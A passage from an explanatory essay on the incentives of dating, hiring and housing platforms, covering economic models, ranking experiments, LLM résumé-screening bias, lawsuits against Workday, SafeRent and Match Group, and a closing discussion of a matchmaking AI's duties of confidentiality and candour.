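| Deliberately mixed | $50 | 4 months | 2 months | $50,000 |

More data can make the service worse. In the random row, the operator knows nobody's type and popular users still hold out for each other. With data on types, the operator could cut everyone's wait to a month, but it earns more by making the waits longer than they would be under random matching. It needs the data to do this because it has to know whom popular users will refuse.

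In all four rows, people end up with the same kind of partner sooner or later, but other fees can also produce the wrong couples. At a single fee of $133, for example, the operator could recommend only ordinary people to popular users, who would accept because waiting would cost another $133 and bring the same kind of recommendation. The total benefit on each side would fall from $70,000 to $60,000 a month, while the operator would earn about $53,300.

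Advertising has a similar effect to a low fee. Showing users twice as many adverts in a month annoys them more without doubling the revenue, so the operator earns more by spreading the adverts over a long stay. It then loses money if it gives people a good match straight away, unless many of them would leave while waiting.

Overconfident users make delay even more profitable. Suppose some ordinary users believe they are popular. They refuse other ordinary people, popular people refuse them, and they keep paying until they give up. To exploit this, the operator has to lower the fee for popular users, because at $400 even a popular person would take an ordinary partner rather than pay again. If 5% of users drop out each month, Gieselmann's formula implies that the lower fee pays off once about 2% of ordinary users are overconfident. As evidence of overconfidence, Gieselmann cites research showing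 that most online daters write to people more desirable than themselves. But sending a message takes little effort, so they may write even when they know a reply is unlikely.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that everyone agrees about who is desirable. If tastes vary, the operator can't so easily find people whom a given user will refuse. But the operator only needs to know who is popular in general, which questionnaires predicted to some extent and an app with millions of swipes can measure directly. It doesn't need to predict who will especially like whom, which the speed-dating research described earlier failed to do.

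### Couples who break up and come back

Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, assume the opposite, that people differ in taste and nobody is better than anyone else. Couples leave the service together, gradually learn how well they suit each other, and either stay together or break up and pay to return. The first search is free. If each match has a probability γ of lasting, the average user returns 1/γ − 1 times. With a $20 fee for each return, the operator earns an average of $60 per user if a quarter of matches last, and $20 if half do.

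The operator can improve its service by introducing people faster or by predicting better who will suit whom. Users gain from both improvements, but only faster introductions raise the operator's profit, because users who can easily find someone else are quicker to leave a mediocre partner. Better predictions lower profit because more couples stay together. Antler and colleagues conclude that a monopolist has no reason to invest in better predictions, or even to use all the information it already has.

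This suggests that an operator of one of the new AI services would gain more from software that finds a free evening and books the café than from software that can tell whether two people will still like each other in a year. Gieselmann's operator has to knowingly recommend unsuitable people, but this one only has to avoid building a better model, which would be much harder for an outsider to detect.

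### What happens when software maximises return visits

Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, study how much users could lose when a platform matches them to maximise return visits. They assume that people who get a terrible match give up, people who get a perfect one don't need to return, and people in between are the most likely to come back, so the platform would favour middling matches. The price of anarchy is the users' total benefit under this matching divided by the highest possible total, in the worst case. If the chance of returning is u(1 − u), where u is a user's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, users are guaranteed at least 18% of the highest possible total. This guarantee is weak, but it holds however large the service grows.

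They also ran an experiment with 287 people, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. Software assigned each player to a slot machine, presented as a planet to mine. In each round, players could keep their machine, ask for another, or quit and take 6 cents for every round left. One version of the software maximised players' total earnings and the other maximised requests for a new machine.

The second version got at least 50% more requests, and its players earned less than they would have from random assignment. Yet they weren't significantly more likely to quit. Where good machines were scarcest, they earned on average about what they would have received for quitting. The software had learned from players' choices how little they would accept without quitting, though nobody had given it the 6-cent figure.

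The players chose between machines, which can't refuse anyone, and the software had every machine's average payoff, while a dating service has much less information. Players also couldn't warn newcomers, so the experiment leaves out reputation. But it does show that mismatches can happen without anyone intending them. A company that trains its software to maximise return visits could end up with bad recommendations even if all its staff wanted good ones.

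### Ranking people so that they stay

Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, propose making retention the goal. They argue that most platforms ultimately want retention, and that equal or proportional exposure achieves it only by luck. Their method, MRet, estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on their number of matches (mutual likes). The first few matches usually raise this chance much more than later ones.

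When Sam logs in, MRet estimates how each possible recommendation would affect his chance of staying on the platform and the other person's. Suppose that showing him Ines would raise his chance by 6 percentage points but leave hers unchanged, because she already has thirty matches. Showing him Joan would raise his by 4 points and hers by 5. MRet ranks Joan first because the combined gain is 9 points, compared with 6 for Ines. Finding the best complete list is too slow in large markets, so the method scores each candidate separately and sorts by score. In a test with 20 people on each side, this did almost as well as checking every possible list.

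Kishimoto and colleagues first simulated 1,000 people on each side, with invented tastes and retention curves. MRet retained more users than the alternatives but produced only about 70% as many matches as a rule that maximised them. That rule retained hardly more people than random lists did, because its extra matches went to users who already had plenty.

They then built a simulation from the records of a large Japanese dating platform, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had been relatively active. They used an algorithm to predict the result for pairs who had never interacted, and drew the retention curves from 60,000 other records. MRet again retained the most users. This time the match-maximising rule came second, and the fairness-based and random lists did badly because matches were so rare.

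For users, MRet could be an improvement on maximising matches. It takes matches from people who barely notice them and gives them to people who are about to give up, which is roughly what a rule favouring the worse-off would do. But the measure of success used with the Japanese data is flawed. The researchers counted people who had logged in during February 2025 as retained if they logged in again in March. If Ruth met someone wonderful in February and deleted the app, she counts as a loss, just like a man who left because nobody had answered him. Marketing researchers call departures like hers "positive churn", but login records don't distinguish them from other departures.

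This mistake can't do much harm in the current version of MRet, because its curves depend on how many matches people have, not on who the matches are. It counts a future husband the same as a man who never replies. A version that also learned from the details of each pair would detect that some pairs tend to leave the app together, and a rule that maximises logins would then learn to keep such people apart.

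A platform also needn't value every user's retention equally. Kishimoto and colleagues note that men are often the paying side in online dating, so a company may care more about keeping them. If MRet gave Sam's retention twice the weight of Maya's, it would choose which men to show her more for their benefit than for hers.

### Reputation, rivals and network effects

Companies reply that bad matches hurt their business. Match Group owns at least 45 dating apps, including Tinder, OkCupid and Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". The company told Michigan Public, for *The dating app paradox*, that its business depends on "successful outcomes" rather than on how long people stay on its apps, because satisfied users promote its brands.

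This argument has some merit. People choose dating apps partly on their friends' advice, and most users who leave do so without a partner, so a service that helped more of them would have a better reputation and might keep them longer. A service that gave people nothing would soon lose its paying users. In the Japanese data, users with few matches were the most likely to stop using the service.

But a reputation for getting people dates is easier to earn than one for creating lasting couples, because users can tell within weeks whether an app gets them dates. They also can't judge matches the app never showed them. If Maya would have been happiest with one of those people, neither she nor her friends will know to blame the company.

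Competition should help too. In another version of the model by Abeliuk and colleagues, disappointed users may switch to a rival. The less likely they are to return, the closer the operator's best policy comes to giving everyone the best possible match. Yue Wu and Paddy Padmanabhan, who built a model of competing matchmakers with Kaifu Zhang, reach a similar conclusion in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* (2018). A monopolist that can charge high fees is reluctant to lose the people who pay them, whereas competing firms have thin margins and must keep improving. The effect is weaker when users are in no hurry, because they will tolerate a cheap, mediocre service.

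It is less clear how much dating apps compete in practice. Someone who gives up on Tinder and joins Hinge is still Match Group's customer. Gieselmann also cites evidence that users treat even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent products. If so, a bad experience on one may not send them to the other.

Wu and Padmanabhan's model implies that network effects, the advantage a service gets from having many users, discourage good matching, even though they also make it more valuable to attract newcomers. Each couple that leaves makes the service less useful to those who remain, so the more users care about its size, the more the operator loses by matching people well.

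### Evidence of deliberate mismatching

The models show that operators could profit from worse matches, but they don't show that any operator has deliberately made them. Good evidence of that would be an internal test in which one ranking produced more couples and the company dropped it because income fell, or an instruction to hold back likely partners.

The closest example is an anecdote from recruiting. A senior executive complained to Wu and Padmanabhan's team that his firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales staff could replace them, so the firm experimented with a less effective version. This matches the predicted behaviour, but the firm is unnamed, and the account is second-hand and not about dating. Wu and Padmanabhan add that they don't claim firms deliberately provide poor technology.

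In 2014, OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder admitted on the company's blog that it had told some pairs with a compatibility score of 30% that their score was 90%. He said the aim was to find out whether the score worked or people merely believed in it. OkCupid deliberately deceived these users about the quality of their match, but this is not evidence that it planned to prolong anyone's search.

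The best-known legal case is mainly about selling and billing. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Match Group over its site Match.com. It alleged that the company:

- told people without a subscription that someone was interested in them, when it had already flagged that person's account as probably fraudulent;
- promised six free months to subscribers who didn't "meet someone special", without making the conditions clear;
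- made subscriptions hard to cancel, and locked out customers who had disputed a charge.

Match Group agreed in 2025 to pay $14 million to settle the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A company can make cancellation difficult while still recommending the best partners it can find, so the billing claims are weak evidence about how it ranks partners. The claim about fraudulent accounts is more relevant because it concerns false hopes of a match. But the alleged tactic was a way to sell first subscriptions, whereas Gieselmann's operator delays people who are already paying.

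A private lawsuit, Oksayan v. Match Group, is more directly relevant to the argument about engagement. The complaint, filed in California on February 14, 2024, alleges that the company's notifications "prey on users' fear of missing out" to hold their attention all day. Gieselmann quotes it as an example of the tactics that keep people searching. However, the complaint is one side's account, and an app could send manipulative notifications about good matches.

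Some apps openly charge for access to promising matches. Cui and Hamilton give Hinge's roses and Tinder's Top Picks as examples of features that separate likely matches from unlikely ones. Michigan Public describes a viral video in which a Hinge user complained that the app was putting desirable matches "behind a paywall". If a free user's ordinary list is worse as a result, the company has made some recommendations worse to sell others. The company could answer that paying users have to get something for their money, and that free users can still meet people.

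There is good evidence that dating companies have misled or pressured customers, and much weaker evidence that they have held back good partners to keep people paying. The lack of stronger evidence isn't very reassuring, because software trained to increase return visits, or a failure to build a better model, could have the same effect and may leave no incriminating documents.

### Changing how the operator gets paid

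A different way of charging could remove much of the motive. Take the service with 1,000 newcomers a month, where 20% of users give up each month, and suppose it doubles the share who find a partner from 5% to 10%. Three ways of charging would bring in the same amount before the improvement and very different amounts after it:

| How users pay | Monthly income before | Monthly income after |
|---|---|---|
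| $20 a month | $80,000 | $66,700 |
| $80 on joining | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $400 on leaving with a partner | $80,000 | $133,300 |

Cui and Hamilton compared monthly subscriptions with a single fee for the whole search. Suppose a service has two groups of candidates for Sam and shows him one group a month. He has a 50% chance of finding a partner in one and a 10% chance in the other. His overall chance is 55% whichever group comes first. At $20 a month, the service expects to earn $38 if it shows the worse group first, since he will probably still be subscribed in the second month, but only $30 if it shows the better group first. With a single fee, it earns the same either way and saves money if he leaves early, so it shows him the better group first.

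In their model, when running costs are low and matching is slow, as they probably are online, a single upfront fee earns the operator more than a subscription and also matches more users. They suggest that subscriptions survive partly because a subscription always earns at least 37% as much and is far easier to run. People can also try a subscription for a month and stop, whereas a large upfront fee requires trust, because once the company has the money, only its reputation and the contract give it a reason to work. Selective Search, an expensive matchmaking firm, deals with this by promising a set number of introductions over a set period.

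A single upfront fee removes the platform's reason to delay a match, but not its reason to make one that won't last. Antler and colleagues found that their results were essentially the same whether users paid monthly or once per search, since in both cases the operator earns more when couples break up and search again.

Payment on success gives the operator the strongest reason to find partners quickly, and Wu and Padmanabhan favour commissions where they are practical. However, couples can avoid the fee by denying that they are together. Cui and Hamilton suggest that governments could help by confirming marriages, but an operator paid only for marriages would earn nothing from couples who are happy without marrying, and would have a reason to push people towards weddings. If it collected the fee after three months together instead, it would earn nothing more if the couple stayed together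 longer. Known's $15 fee per date is easy to enforce because it is small, but it rewards the operator only for dates.

A success fee would also change whom the operator works for. If Tom will probably find someone within weeks and Sam may need two years, the operator earns more per hour of effort from Tom. It might neglect Sam or turn him away, whereas a subscription service has a reason to keep him. A higher fee for people who are harder to match would correct this, but many would find it insulting. If only one side pays, as employers usually do in hiring, the operator has a reason to make matches that satisfy the payer.

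A public or non-profit operator can avoid the problem by not charging, since a longer search then brings in no money. Cui and Hamilton mention government dating services in Japan and Singapore, and Singapore's FirstDate is a current example. But public bodies have to justify their budgets. If officials judge a service by its number of active users, its staff will have much the same reason as a company to keep people searching. If they judge it by marriages, it may neglect anyone who is unlikely to marry soon. Without rivals or profits, it may also have little reason to replace a poor algorithm.

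Any operator, public or private, could ask people why they are leaving and count those who have found someone as successes. Some would not answer and others would lie, but even a rough figure would be better than treating Ruth's new relationship as a failure. A company would still have to be willing to act on that figure even when doing so reduced next month's income.

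## Hiring and housing, where the two sides are unequal

Employers usually pay the matchmaker, and landlords often do. Both also tend to have more alternatives than applicants. A landlord with 30 applicants loses little when one withdraws, while the applicant may have found only one flat she can afford. Employers and landlords also do the screening, so they see an applicant's history and scores, while the applicant sees an advertisement. There are exceptions, such as a café competing for a cook whom five restaurants want. But where these three inequalities hold, each can tilt a ranking towards the stronger side, even if nobody at the operator wants that.

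Suppose employers pay by subscription and are slightly more likely to renew when a vacancy attracts 200 applicants instead of 50. Software trained to maximise revenue will then send 200 applicants. The extra 150 people may each spend an hour on an application, but those hours don't appear in the revenue data.

Suppose a letting site tests a longer application form that saves each landlord ten minutes but takes each applicant an extra hour. Landlords can advertise elsewhere, so saving them time keeps a few more of them on the site. Tenants have to go where the flats are, so none of them leave despite the extra hour. If the site judges the form by counting departures, it will conclude that the form helps landlords and does tenants no harm.

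**Screening.** Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and the software passes 10 people, 8 of whom would. The employer sees a success rate of 80%. Nobody sees how the 12 good applicants it rejected would have performed, so retraining the software on the people hired won't correct the mistake.

Employers using recruiting software from Workday, an American company, received about 13 applications for every job offer they made in 2024. The totals were more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers, according to testimony reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

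### When a platform should favour one side

The economists Jean-Charles Rochet, Jean Tirole and Mark Armstrong developed the standard theory of pricing for platforms with two sides. In Armstrong's version, a monopolist charges each member

the cost of serving them − the value they add for the other side + a mark-up.

The mark-up is smaller for people who are quick to leave when prices rise. If a job seeker costs $5 to serve and adds $12 to what employers will pay, her price before the mark-up is −$7, so the platform should let her in free unless the mark-up is more than $7.

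This theory mostly assumes that everyone on one side can deal with everyone on the other, as cardholders and shops can. Marx and Schummer (2021), in *Revenue from matching platforms*, studied platforms where each match is exclusive and people pay only if matched. They found that a shortage on one side does not by itself justify charging that side more.

In a small example, one employer has one post and three candidates want it. Each person's value for a given match is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the platform wants $500 per match. If the employer pays the whole fee, a match happens when at least one candidate is worth $500 or more to the employer, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The probability is the same if the hired candidate pays the whole fee, because the post must then be worth $500 or more to at least one candidate. Splitting the fee equally is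 better for the platform. For each candidate, there is then a 0.75² = 56% chance that both sides value the match at $250 or more, which raises the chance of a match to 92%.

Who should pay depends on how each side values the possible matches. The employer should pay if all three candidates put the same value on the post, because charging them $500 leaves only a 50% chance of a match. If the employer sees the candidates as interchangeable, the candidates should pay. Marx and Schummer note that fees for joining, by contrast, would typically fall more heavily on the scarcer side, which can expect to gain more from taking part.

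All of this concerns revenue. A platform that charges one side less doesn't necessarily give that side's interests more weight. It may let job seekers join for free because employers will pay to reach them.

### Why job seekers usually pay nothing

The International Labour Organization's 1997 convention on private employment agencies bans agencies from charging workers, with limited exceptions, and more than thirty countries have ratified it. Britain has a similar ban, with exceptions for some work such as modelling.

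In 1917 the US Supreme Court struck down a Washington State ban on charging workers fees for finding them jobs. In dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis described employment agents who shared their fees with foremen, who then dismissed workers quickly so that the next ones would pay. Their incentive was a cruder version of the one a dating operator has when it profits from breakups. Desperate people are also easy to overcharge, and migrant workers still sometimes borrow heavily to pay recruiters and then can't afford to leave a bad job.

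A ban removes these abuses, but it also leaves the employer as the agency's only paying customer. Suppose an agency earns 20% of a candidate's first-year salary. It could place her now at $60,000, or spend another month finding her a job at $66,000. The second job would pay her $6,000 more a year but earn the agency only a single extra $1,200. The agency will probably advise her to take the first job, and she can't lawfully pay it to keep looking. The ban may not even save her the whole fee, since an employer who pays an agency $12,000 may offer a lower salary. The ban still seems right for people with few savings, but someone other than the agency then has to look after their interests.

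Housing has moved in the same direction. England banned most letting fees for tenants in 2019, and since June 2025 New York City has required whoever hires a broker, usually the landlord, to pay the fee.

### Experiments with job recommendations

Recommendations can help employers fill vacancies. John Horton (2017), in *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations*, reported an experiment on an online marketplace for freelance work. Employers with technical vacancies who received suggestions of whom to invite filled 20% more of those vacancies than a control group did, with no sign that other candidates lost out. The gain was largest for vacancies likely to attract few applicants.

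For job seekers, the best evidence comes from Denmark's public job site. In *Digital Tools and Job Search*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned job seekers to four groups. One saw how many local vacancies fitted their search profile, another saw up to three alternative occupations based on their profile and on past moves between jobs, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers also varied, by region, the share of job seekers who got advice, to measure what happened when many people received it at once.

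*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports that advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% in regions where fewer than half of job seekers received it. Where more people received it, other advised job seekers suffered substantial losses because they were competing for similar vacancies, according to a summary from UniDistance (2023), a Swiss university.

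An older Danish programme, which gave unemployed people help and obligations rather than algorithmic tips, hurt those who didn't take part. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, by Gautier, Muller and colleagues, compares regions that ran the programme with regions that didn't. Non-participants in the programme's regions found work more slowly after it began. The paper's model implies that a national roll-out would reduce welfare, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the experiment would have recommended one.

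The effect of a suggestion also depends on who receives it. In an experiment reported in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), occupational recommendations led job seekers with accurate or favourable beliefs about their prospects to send 11% more applications to posted vacancies, and 21% more to the suggested occupations. Pessimistic job seekers largely ignored the suggestions, but they sent unsolicited applications to more employers, and their chances of finding work improved. This might be useful, since unsolicited applications don't add to the competition for advertised jobs.

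The French public employment service tested what a recommender should aim for. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that a vacancy's value to a job seeker depends on how much better off the job would make her and on the chance that an application succeeds. In simplified form, with an application that costs 0.2 units of effort:

| Job | Gain if hired | Chance of success | Expected gain after effort |
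|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 10 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Good job | 4 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Easy job | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |

Ranking by taste puts the dream job first and ranking by predicted hires puts the easy job first, but the job seeker would do best to see the good job first. Ranking by predicted applications doesn't quite solve the problem, because she would apply for all three. Her applications show that each job is worth the effort of applying, but not by how much.

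In one randomised experiment, job seekers responded better to lists that combined their stated preferences with their predicted chances of being hired than to lists based on either alone. In a second, two new lists did much better than the originals: one based on predicted applications, and one that approximated the ideal ranking. The approximation was only slightly better than the list based on predicted applications, and came close to the best possible under the model. So optimising for behaviour left job seekers only slightly worse off here, although other markets could differ.

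These experiments compared lists and weren't designed to measure whether recommendations raise employment. The welfare measure also covers only job seekers, and employers' wishes affect it only through the chance of being hired. And if the service sent everyone in a town the same good job, the 30% would soon be wrong, as in Denmark.

### Software that reads résumés and conducts interviews

Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to choose among those résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested what happens when the same model does both. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models write alternative versions, and asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one.

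With quality controlled for, the major models' bias towards their own versions of résumés was 67% to 82% on the researchers' measure. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Matching the employer's exact model may matter less than this suggests. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for résumés they had written over those written by other models, though DeepSeek-V3 did. With GPT-4o, the applicants at a disadvantage are therefore mainly those who used no AI. Instructing a model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text, reduced the bias against human résumés by 17% to 63%.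 These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But an employer who hasn't checked could be rewarding a writing style without knowing it, and a standard comparison of racial groups might not detect this.

Models can also show racial and gender bias in unexpected directions. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding realistic details about the company to the prompt led models that had seemed fair in simpler tests to favour Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps in interview rates were as large as 12%.

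The evidence on AI interviewers is more encouraging. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

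Both sides seem to have gained, perhaps because the AI drew out more useful answers. It may have helped that the firm hires constantly and so can make more offers, whereas an employer with a single post can only change who gets it. It may also have helped that the AI gathered the information but people judged it, which delegates much less than letting software reject applicants.

### Mobley v. Workday

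American courts are considering who is responsible when employers delegate more than that. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

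Workday replied that it only sells software. But federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin reasoned as follows:

1. An employer can't escape the law by handing a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to someone else.
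2. Whoever takes over that function as the employer's agent can be liable for how it is done.
3. The law doesn't distinguish between a human agent and an automated one.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria.
5. Workday can therefore be sued as the employers' agent.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody else would be either unless the law also covered employers' agents. She contrasted this vendor with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to remove everyone over 40, which is only a tool. She also held that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because he didn't sufficiently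 allege that it finds workers for employers.

At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, roughly the American term for indirect discrimination. The case has since grown:

- In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join the age claim.
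- In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring such age claims, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
- In June she kept claims under Californian law alive because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.
- In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.
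- On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those 15,000 people, and that each employer chooses which features to switch on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs' statements describe the same silence and rejections at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. If that is right, it's a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because people can hardly blame a ranking for their rejections if it never took place. But applicants have no way to find out whether software ranked them, so the screening side holds most of the evidence. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

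In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) proposes a test for whose agent a screening tool is, based on how much of the decision the employer hands over. A vendor that only supplies a searchable database of candidates is not an agent, but one whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is. Software that recommends candidates is harder to classify, and Chang would look at what recruiters do with the recommendations. If recruiters almost never overrule them, the vendor is effectively making the decision.

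Chang argues that Workday can be the employers' agent even though they can't see inside its models. In Chang's view, agency law requires only the right to control, which employers keep because they can switch off features, overrule a result or cancel the contract. Californian regulations from October 2025 adopt a similar definition of an agent, including one that works through an automated system. Chang is arguing for liability, though, and a judge may find it harder to measure how often thousands of recruiters defer to a score.

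The test gives vendors a reason to make sure recruiters really review recommendations, but vendors also sell their software by promising to save recruiters time.

Even if Mobley wins, Workday will be the employers' agent, not his. Discrimination law would require it to treat him equally, but it wouldn't have to look for a job that suits him or recommend him to employers. In another lawsuit, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled reports on job applicants without their knowledge and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success". They rely on credit-reporting laws, which give people the right to see reports about them and dispute mistakes.

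### Airbnb and the host who might say no

A ranking can also reproduce the prejudice of the people it ranks. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities, using guest profiles that were identical except for the names. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively Black names, a relative difference of 16%. The gap appeared among hosts who shared their homes and among those with several properties.

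The guests had no reviews, which probably increased the discrimination. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang (2020) found a gap of 19 percentage points for guests without reviews, and no clear gap once each guest had one positive review. Some hosts apparently used race to guess what they would have learned from a review. That is still discrimination, and a new guest can't get a first review until a host accepts her.

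In 2018, Airbnb engineers Mihajlo Grbovic and Haibin Cheng described how the company trained its search ranking on hosts' past rejections, so that guests would see fewer listings whose hosts were likely to refuse them. This usually helps both sides by preventing pointless requests, such as asking for one night from a host who never takes one-night bookings.

But suppose one host accepts 60% of all guests, while another accepts 70% of white guests and 40% of Black guests. If the two flats are equally good and the software predicts acceptance accurately, it will rank the first host's flat higher for a Black guest and the second's higher for a white guest. This saves the Black guest time but makes her less likely to find a flat she might have got. It can happen even without data on her race, if language, location or some other detail partly reveals it. As in the Breeze case, the platform would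 be building individual prejudice into its service.

The prejudiced host would then receive fewer requests from Black guests and so reject fewer of them. Rejection statistics would improve even if Black guests had fewer homes to choose from.

Ranking hosts for every guest by overall acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily help. If a fifth of guests are Black, the prejudiced host accepts 64% overall and still ranks above the fair one, so Black guests would waste more requests. A better remedy is to give hosts less opportunity to discriminate. Airbnb has expanded Instant Book, which lets guests book without the host's approval, and since 2018 it has hidden guests' photos until a host accepts.

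Airbnb also began to measure the problem through Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020. An outside partner judges what race guests appear to be from their names and photos, and the project compares how often their attempts to book succeed. In the United States in 2021, the rate was 94.1% for guests perceived as white and 91.4% for those perceived as Black, so attempts by guests perceived as Black failed about 1.5 times as often (8.6% against 5.9%). These figures can't show how far discrimination has fallen since the 2017 experiment, because they cover real guests, many with reviews, and include instant bookings. They also count only attempts, so they would not capture any effect of ranking on which homes people see.

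### SafeRent and the score a tenant can't answer

Tenant screening combines all three inequalities. The landlord buys a report about the applicant, can usually choose someone else, and may know little about how the score works. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher and a reference from a longtime landlord. The building's management rejected her because her SafeRent score was too low and told her it couldn't override the result.

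She and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They argued that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for vouchers, which cover much of the rent with public money. They said this would disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants, who on average have lower credit scores and are more likely to hold vouchers. SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing discrimination claims against the company to proceed.

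SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless independent experts had validated the score. The legal question remains open, as it does with Workday, but the case shows how a score can fail both sides. If a voucher reliably covers most of the rent, a landlord who rejects its holder over an old credit card debt may be losing a good tenant.

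### Should the weaker side count for more?

Equal weight per person already protects weaker people to some extent, since losing a home usually matters more than waiting another week for a tenant. The argument for going further concerns measurement:

1. Operators judge how well they serve people from behaviour, such as payments, renewals and departures.
2. People with few alternatives keep using a service even when it treats them badly.
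3. Behaviour therefore understates their losses.
4. Extra weight can correct for this.

If a change reduces each applicant's welfare by 3 units but the measured loss is only 1, multiplying applicants' measured losses by three corrects the error. This correction doesn't depend on any special concern for the poor. People who think benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off have another reason to give applicants more weight.

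The argument is sound, but nobody knows the right multiple, and being an applicant is only a rough sign of being the weaker side. A sought-after engineer applying to a small charity needs no help, and a pensioner who lets her only spare room may suffer more from one bad tenant than a well-paid tenant would from one refusal. A platform could instead judge weakness by how few offers a person has received.

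The main objection is that employers and landlords will leave. Suppose a site has 1,000 flats, and each letting is worth 10 to the tenant. A new rule, such as limits on what landlords may screen for, raises this to 12. Tenants as a group gain if fewer than about one landlord in six leaves and lose if more do, because 833 flats worth 12 each give about the same total as 1,000 worth 10. That limit is higher if the departing landlords let their flats elsewhere on similar terms, and lower if they sell them or rent only to friends.

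This objection is good against burdensome rules but weak against many others. Letting applicants correct an error puts almost no burden on landlords and may help them find a better tenant. Many hosts have stayed with Airbnb since it began hiding guests' photos. The objection is also weaker when a law binds every platform, because employers can't avoid the rules by switching to a rival. They could still hire through friends and staff referrals, which would be worse for anyone without connections.

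For those reasons, minimum protections seem easier to defend than giving the weaker side a large extra weight in the ranking. Banning fees, explaining rejections and letting people contest them would help the weaker side regardless of its weight. These protections also leave the employer free to hire the person who would do the job best, and most applicants want a chance to show that they are that person.

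## One AI for both sides, or a separate agent for each

Suppose Ben tells a dating service's AI, in confidence, that he plans to move abroad in six months. Alice has told the same AI that she wants a lasting relationship, and they otherwise look like an excellent match. The AI could tell Alice about the move, leave them unmatched without saying why, or ask Ben whether it may tell her.

Telling Alice protects her but breaks Ben's confidence. Other users would soon confide less, and the AI would then make worse matches for everyone.

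If the AI leaves them unmatched, Alice learns nothing, but the AI has still used Ben's remark for her benefit, and Ben doesn't know that it lost him an introduction. American agency law normally forbids an agent to reveal a client's secrets or use them for someone else's purposes. The AI may also be wrong about Alice, who might be glad to move abroad with the right man.

Asking Ben seems best, but if the AI asks whether it may tell Alice, it reveals what she wants. It could instead ask whether it may mention the move to people who are looking for a lasting relationship. If he agrees, Alice can decide for herself. If he refuses, the AI probably shouldn't propose the match, because it would be recommending a man it has good reason to think is wrong for her. It should explain this to Ben before he answers, so that he knows he would lose matches by keeping the move secret.

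Ben may still wish he had said nothing. A service can avoid much of the problem by asking everyone at the start how long they expect to stay in the area, and telling them that possible partners will see the answer. (Some secrets deserve no such care. If Ben had said he meant to hurt the next woman he met, the AI shouldn't wait for his permission to act.)

The case involves four duties that people often run together:

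- Loyalty means putting one person's interests first.
- Confidentiality means not revealing or misusing what someone has said in private.
- Candour means not misleading anyone, whether by a false statement or by a true one that leaves a false impression.
- Impartiality means giving no user's interests extra weight because of who they are.

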